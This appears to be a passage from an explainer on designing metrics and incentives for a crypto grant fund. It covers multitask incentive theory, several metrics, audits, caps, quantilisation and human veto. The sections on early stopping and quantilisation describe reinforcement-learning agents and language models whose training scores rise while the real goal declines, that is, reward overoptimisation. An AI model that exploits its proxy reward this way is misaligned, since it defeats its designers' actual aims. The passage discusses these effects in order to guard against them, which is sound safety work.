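*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) leaves out risk and derives the best reward rate for a distorted measure. Suppose a project team can put effort a₁ into improving its service and effort a₂ into protecting users from losses.

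1. The team's work is worth f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ to the fund and raises the metric by g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, apart from random noise.
2. The fund pays a fixed sum plus b for each unit of the metric.
3. Effort costs the team ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each extra unit costs more than the last. The team adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which gives a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂.
4. The surplus, meaning the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|². Here f·g stands for f₁g₁ + f₂g₂, and |g|² for g₁² + g₂².
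5. The surplus is highest at b = f·g/|g|².

Suppose each activity is worth 1 per unit, so f = (1, 1), and the metric is deposits, with g = (1, −0.5). The second weight is negative because limits on risky loans protect users but reduce deposits. The best rate is then 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.

| Reward rate, b | Rise in the metric | Value to the fund | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
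| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |

If the fund could pay for value directly, the team would put one unit of effort into each activity and the surplus would be 1. Even the best rate on this metric yields only a tenth of that surplus. If the rate is above 0.8, twice the best rate, the fund would do better not to reward deposits at all.

In this example, the value to the fund keeps rising with the rate, but the team's effort costs more than it is worth, partly because the team is working to remove protections. The team bears that cost at first, but a team that can decline the grant will want a larger fixed payment to cover it.

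A close correlation between the metric and the goal does not by itself justify a high rate, and Gibbons credits Baker with showing why. The formula depends only on the effects of the team's own efforts, which past records may not reveal. For example, a rising crypto market can lift both deposits and use, producing a strong correlation even if nothing that teams do to attract deposits brings in users.

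The formula also assumes that work on one activity doesn't make the other harder, and Gibbons notes that this excludes tasks that compete for attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study that case in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Suppose a team will work ten hours a day for a fixed grant and doesn't mind how it divides them. It will split its time evenly between deposits and security if the fund asks. But if the fund adds even a small reward for deposits, the team will spend all ten hours on deposits. If the project is useless without security, the fund does best to offer no reward for deposits.

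Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of output and workers respond strongly to rewards. Their leading example is paying teachers by test scores. Critics expected this to make teachers spend less time on curiosity and writing. More generally, the reward for one task should fall as performance in competing tasks becomes harder to measure.

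They also describe two substitutes for rewards. An employer can restrict the competing activity. The fund, for instance, might forbid teams to spend grant money on bonuses for depositors. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For example, the fund could pay a separate firm a fixed fee to check each project's security, and then reward the team more strongly for growth.

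A theoretical paper, *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026), also suggests appointing someone who already cares too much about the badly measured activity. In the example above, a team that would put 1.5 units of effort into protection without any reward would put exactly one unit into each activity at a rate of 1. But the fund would have to know what motivates a team, and every applicant would have a reason to claim to care strongly about security.

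### When a second metric helps

In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) compares several ways to make metrics harder to exploit. The most familiar is to use several metrics, which can reduce error when their errors are independent. In the running example, the best-scoring of 22 projects has an expected effect of $13.5 million. Scoring each project by the average of two forecasts with independent errors raises this to about $15.6 million, and using four forecasts raises it to $17.1 million.

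Forecasters read the same websites and watch the same prices, so their errors are often correlated. If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, adding a second forecast raises the expected effect only to $13.9 million, and adding an unlimited number raises it only to $14.2 million. Two independent forecasts would raise it more than a thousand forecasts this correlated. When a single forecast can be very wrong, the median of three is safer than the average. An error of $90 million in one forecast moves the average by $30 million but may hardly move the median.

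The fund can also add a second metric to reward what the first one does not. Suppose it finds a measure of protection alone, with weights (0, 1), and pays 1 per unit of deposits and 1.5 per unit of protection. The team then chooses one unit of each activity, and the surplus rises from 0.1 to the ideal value of 1. With the second metric in place, the fund can safely reward deposits more than twice as strongly as before.

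Now suppose the new metric counts users who have avoided losses, and that each unit of effort spent on fake accounts raises it by 3. If the fund doesn't know this and keeps the same two rates, the team does the same useful work but also puts 4.5 units of effort into fake accounts. The surplus falls to about −9.1, far worse than paying no reward. If the fund knows, it can lower the rates to about 0.45 and 0.12, which gives a surplus of 0.17. A second metric never hurts a designer who knows every way to cheat and sets the rates accordingly, but any other designer needs one that is hard to fake as well as relevant.

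Manheim makes a similar point about schools, where testing more subjects does not stop pupils from cheating in exams and takes up more lesson time. He adds that combining many measures into one score makes the score harder to game but also makes it harder for the designers to see how people might game it. Majka and El-Mhamdi's theorems cover only one proxy at a time, and they list combining several proxies as future work.

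### Secrecy, chance and judgement after the fact

A team can't deliberately inflate a metric if it doesn't know which one the fund will use. Manheim thinks secrecy can work when people understand the goal well enough to pursue it without knowing the metric. But secrecy becomes less effective with use, because after one round the 22 applicants can compare winners with losers and work out much of the formula. The fund would need a new formula each time, as teachers need new exam questions. Staff who know the formula can also sell it. Secrecy works particularly badly for automated rules, because anyone can read a program on a public blockchain, and traders can't forecast a metric that nobody has described to them.

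Randomness can deter cheating even when everyone knows the rule. In an earlier example, the fund paid $1 million to each team with at least $20 million of deposits, and teams could attract each extra dollar with a 10-cent bonus. A team with $18 million could therefore reach the threshold by paying $200,000. Suppose the fund instead measures deposits first and then picks the threshold at random between $18 million and $30 million. Within that range, each extra $1 million of deposits raises a team's chance of a grant by one-twelfth, which is worth about $83,000, but costs $100,000 in bonuses, so no team would gain by paying them.

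This has two drawbacks for the fund. First, the grant also gives no incentive to a team that could attract a million dollars of lasting deposits through $90,000 of honest work. Second, the team whose rich backer supplies deposits for 4 cents per dollar will still climb from $12 million to $30 million. Deterring that team would take a range more than $19 million wide, which would make the grants depend even more on luck. Manheim warns that people may see such rules as unfair and make less effort.

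Random audits separate honest growth from bought deposits more directly. Suppose the line stays at $20 million and the fund withdraws the grant from any winner it catches paying bonuses. A 20% chance of an audit is then enough to deter the team with $12 million, which would have to spend $800,000. Deterring the team with $18 million takes an 80% chance because it would spend much less. The fund could lower that to 20% by making every applicant post $3 million that it loses if caught, but many good small teams don't have $3 million. Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly convict 5% of the honest teams they examine, applying with this scheme costs each honest winner an expected $40,000.

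The fund could also choose the metric after the teams have acted, as Optimism's voters did when they weighted the activity measures in its fourth funding round. Teams can't aim at weights that don't exist yet, and the people who choose the weights can disregard a measure that someone has obviously inflated. But they can also choose weights that favour their friends. Manheim suggests publishing a list of measures in advance, allowing the judges only to drop or reweight items on it, and having an uninvolved third party judge. Teams still learn what the fund valued only after doing the work, so the reward guides their work less.

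Before choosing any of these methods, designers can try to cheat their own rule, which Manheim calls pre-gaming. Even just asking how each candidate could raise the metric would have shown that Rocket Pool couldn't gain measured deposits in Optimism's contest. Designers can also overreact to gaming. If a school found teachers padding their classroom hours and prescribed how they spend every hour, it would lose the benefit of their judgement.

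### Caps and set points

A cap sets a value beyond which increases in the metric earn no further reward. The grant fund has records of projects with up to $50 million of deposits, so it could count only the first $50 million. The straight-line forecast for the project with $400 million would then fall from $273 million of lasting deposits to $35 million. That is still too high, since the project would keep nothing, but the project would no longer outrank all the others by a wide margin.

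The cap also hides the difference when a project really is eight times as useful as the rest. The fund could give every project above $50 million the same score, then have someone check how many depositors each one has and what happened to similar projects elsewhere.

Limits create their own incentives. Manheim repeats an aviation example in which regulators capped crews' working hours. Once airlines had to log those hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, so some crews may have ended up working more than before. In the models that Gibbons reviews, a worker paid a lump sum for reaching a quota stops trying after reaching it. A reward that levels off gradually avoids this sudden stop, but it gives large projects a reason to apply as several small ones.

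A set-point controller also keeps the metric in a familiar range, but people can still manipulate it within that range, as the lender in the interest-rate example did.

### Stopping early

Designers can limit how long a software agent keeps improving the metric, instead of capping how far the metric can count. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule for programs that learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The paper represents each way of behaving as a point whose coordinates record how often the program takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible behaviours fill a shape with flat sides, and any reward is a direction in the same space.

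Training moves the point in the direction of the metric until it hits a side of the shape. It then slides along that side in whichever direction still raises the metric, and the goal may start to fall. The stopping rule follows from the angles:

1. Suppose the designers know that the goal's direction lies within an angle θ of the metric's.
2. A step at an angle φ to the metric's direction raises the metric by cos φ times as much as a step straight along it.
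3. In the worst case, the goal's direction lies a further θ away, so the step lowers the goal if φ + θ exceeds 90°. That is the same as cos φ being less than sin θ.
4. The designers should therefore stop when a step raises the metric by less than sin θ times the most that a step of that length could. If θ is 30°, they stop when the gain has dropped to half.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated worlds, such as grids up to 14 squares wide. Without it, the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. With it, the goal never fell, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Stopping early couldn't have helped in the four-fifths of cases where full optimisation did no harm. The rule makes sense where a decline would be much worse than a missed gain.

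The rule also depends on knowing the angle θ. If θ is larger than the designers think, the result can be as bad as with no rule. They can estimate θ if they have an expensive way to judge the goal directly, such as expert opinion, but the fund gets only five outcomes per round.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that experience with other tasks is a poor guide to when to stop training. The language model trained on medical checklists improved until around step 240, while the legal model was getting worse by step 45. The training scores did not indicate the decline in either case. Developers therefore need a separate measure that they monitor but never reward, and they have to resist using it for anything else. Manheim describes a British reading check that was introduced to identify pupils at risk but was soon used to grade their teachers and schools.

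### Choosing at random from the good options

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed another limit, called quantilisation. The designer starts with a base distribution over options that people consider reasonably safe, such as the grants a sensible committee might make. The agent ranks these options by the metric and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each by its probability in the base distribution.

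No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any cost that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times its expected value under that distribution. This bound applies even to harms that nobody has identified.

Suppose a software agent considers 2,200 spending plans drawn from a distribution in which one plan in 1,000 carries a hidden loss of $10 million. The other plans have effects and forecast errors like those in the running example.

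| How the agent chooses | Expected true effect, apart from disasters | Most that disasters can cost on average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | $0 | $10,000 |
| At random from the top 10% | $12.4m | $100,000 |
| At random from the top 1% | $18.8m | $1m |
| The highest score | $24.5m | $10m |

The last row shows the worst case, in which a disastrous plan always has the highest score. Choosing from the top 1% then gives the best balance. If a disaster cost $1 billion instead, choosing from the top 1% could lose $100 million on average, compared with $10 million for the top 10%, so the agent should be less selective.

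The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If that distribution consists of all the applications received, an exchange could submit 500 versions of the same bad project and fill the top 10% with them. The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of five steps can make a particular sequence 100,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the designer has to apply the limit to whole plans. The fund may also lack a base distribution that is both safe and useful, because the best new projects look unlike anything a committee has approved.

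### Revising the metric

Every metric becomes less useful over time, so Manheim advises setting a date to review it and specifying events that would trigger an earlier review. Polymarket's switch to an average Bitcoin price worked because it removed the one identifiable weakness that manipulators had relied on. Compound's new reward formula only moved the gaming to other markets. Averaging works less well against false prices than against false measurements, because a false price can last for weeks.

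Even successful revisions cause problems, because people anticipate them. If the fund raises each team's target after a good year, teams have reason to hold back. Gibbons describes how the food company Heinz paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings had increased since the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services. A fund can reduce this problem by basing new targets on results across all projects, not on each team's own record. In a decision market, open contracts should also keep their original definition of the metric, or traders will be betting partly on the next revision.

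### Human review and veto

All these methods work on numbers, but some abuses lie in the terms of a proposal, where a person may see them at once. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* recommends that reviewers reject contracts that let a proposer decide later whether to deliver, turn away vague proposals before trading starts, and refuse any proposal that comes with a threat. For some of these abuses, they could also take the proposer's security deposit. The post also proposes two changes to the markets. Letting people who own no tokens bet against a proposal would make it more expensive to push through a wasteful payment. Settling bets at random would reduce the bias from undisclosed news, though the post still recommends that reviewers penalise proposers who withhold information.

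The value of a veto depends on how common abuses are. Suppose a market accepts 100 proposals, where each good one gains the organisation $300,000 and each bad one costs it $1 million. Suppose also that reviewers block 80% of the bad proposals and mistakenly block 10% of the good ones.

| Bad proposals among the 100 | Total gain without review | Total gain with review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $17m | $22.3m |
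| 2 | $27.4m | $26.1m |

With only two bad proposals, the mistakes do more harm than the abuses. But there may be only two because would-be abusers know that someone is checking, so a record of few abuses doesn't show that an organisation could do without its reviewers.

A 10% error rate may be optimistic. In the laboratory experiment on mistrust, suspicious managers did worse than a rule that always followed the highest price. In Britain, though, officials were probably right not to follow the failing £M3 target mechanically. They could see unemployment and the exchange rate, while the managers had little besides the prices. Reviewers are most likely to help if they know something that the metric leaves out, such as a contract's wording.

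A stronger objection is the power that a veto gives reviewers. The gatekeeper post warns that they can pass their own malicious proposals and block other people's. If reviewers have only a veto, their own proposals still have to win in the market, as they would without review, so the new danger is that they can block others. A reviewer who can stop a proposal worth $300,000 can ask for a share of that value, and reviewers as a group can stop any proposal to replace them. The author concedes that review replaces the risk of attacks on the market with dependence on trusted people, but knows of no other defence that covers every case.

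An organisation can keep the veto but limit that power by listing the permitted grounds for refusal, requiring written reasons, setting a deadline after which a proposal goes ahead, and letting somebody else decide on proposals that concern the reviewers. It can also reverse the roles, so that elected people decide and a market can only veto. A bad proposal then has to get past both, but either can also block a good one. This arrangement suits an organisation for which theft is a greater risk than inaction.

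### Remedies for the grant fund

The remedies work on different failures, and several make another failure worse.

| Remedy | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reward rate | Doesn't improve the ranking | Less pressure towards extremes | Less money wasted | Less to gain by cheating |
| Several metrics | Helps if errors are independent | Helps if they cover what the first left out | Little help | Helps if no single trick raises them all |
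| Secrecy, random lines, audits | No help | No help | No help | Helps until cheating becomes cheap |
| Weights chosen afterwards | No help | Can drop a measure that has failed | Little help | Helps, but invites favouritism |
| Caps | Helps against very large errors | Helps if set within the known range | No help | Smaller prize, but a new line to cross |
| Early stopping | Little help | Helps if the error has a known limit | Little help | Little help |
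| Quantilisation | Gives up some of the benefit of selection | Limits expected harm | No help | Fails if applicants control the pool |
| Random comparison group | Shows how large the errors were | Shows harm after the event | Measures the grant's effect | Little help if only winners cheat |
| Regular revision | Improves the correction | Helps if harm appears in time | Helps if the fund has a comparison group | Starts a new round of cheating |
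| Human veto | Can question odd scores | Catches visible harm | Little help | Catches bad terms, but gives reviewers power |

The fund could use as its metric the number of accounts that pass a trust test and still use the project a year after the grant. Unlike deposits, this count partly reflects the value of the tool that stops users sending money to the wrong address. The fund would choose projects by forecasts of the count, shrunk according to how reliable each forecaster has been. Because the count is a poor measure of security, most of each $1 million grant, perhaps $800,000, would be fixed. The remaining $200,000 would depend on the result.

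Activity would be averaged over the final 90 days of the year, so a burst on one day would change the average by only about 1% of the burst's size. Auditors would check a random sample of accounts, which costs less than checking all of them and means a project can't be sure which fake accounts they will find.

The fund could create a comparison group with little loss by paying the three projects with the best forecasts and drawing the other two winners at random from the next six. In the running example, this lowers the expected total effect of the five grants from about $45 million to $41 million. In return, each round provides two funded projects to compare with four unfunded ones, with only chance deciding which were funded. If the number of lasting users varies among such projects with a standard deviation of 1,000, ten rounds would be enough to detect an average effect of about 550 users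 or more, while one round would reveal almost nothing.

Spending would be capped at $1 million per project and $5 million per round, regardless of the forecasts. This is the only limit that works even if nobody knows how the metric will fail. Paying in quarterly instalments would further reduce the possible loss, and banning the use of the money for deposit bonuses would rule out the cheapest way to raise the number of apparent users.

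Reviewers with no stake in any applicant would have two weeks to veto a winner, on published grounds such as false accounts or a contract that makes delivery optional. They could not choose the replacement, which would come from the same random draw. The fund would reconsider the metric every second round, or sooner if survey results from users began to diverge from the count. It should start with one round a year, because each result takes a year to arrive. If it ran a round every three months, it would commit another $15 million or $20 million before it learned the first round's result.
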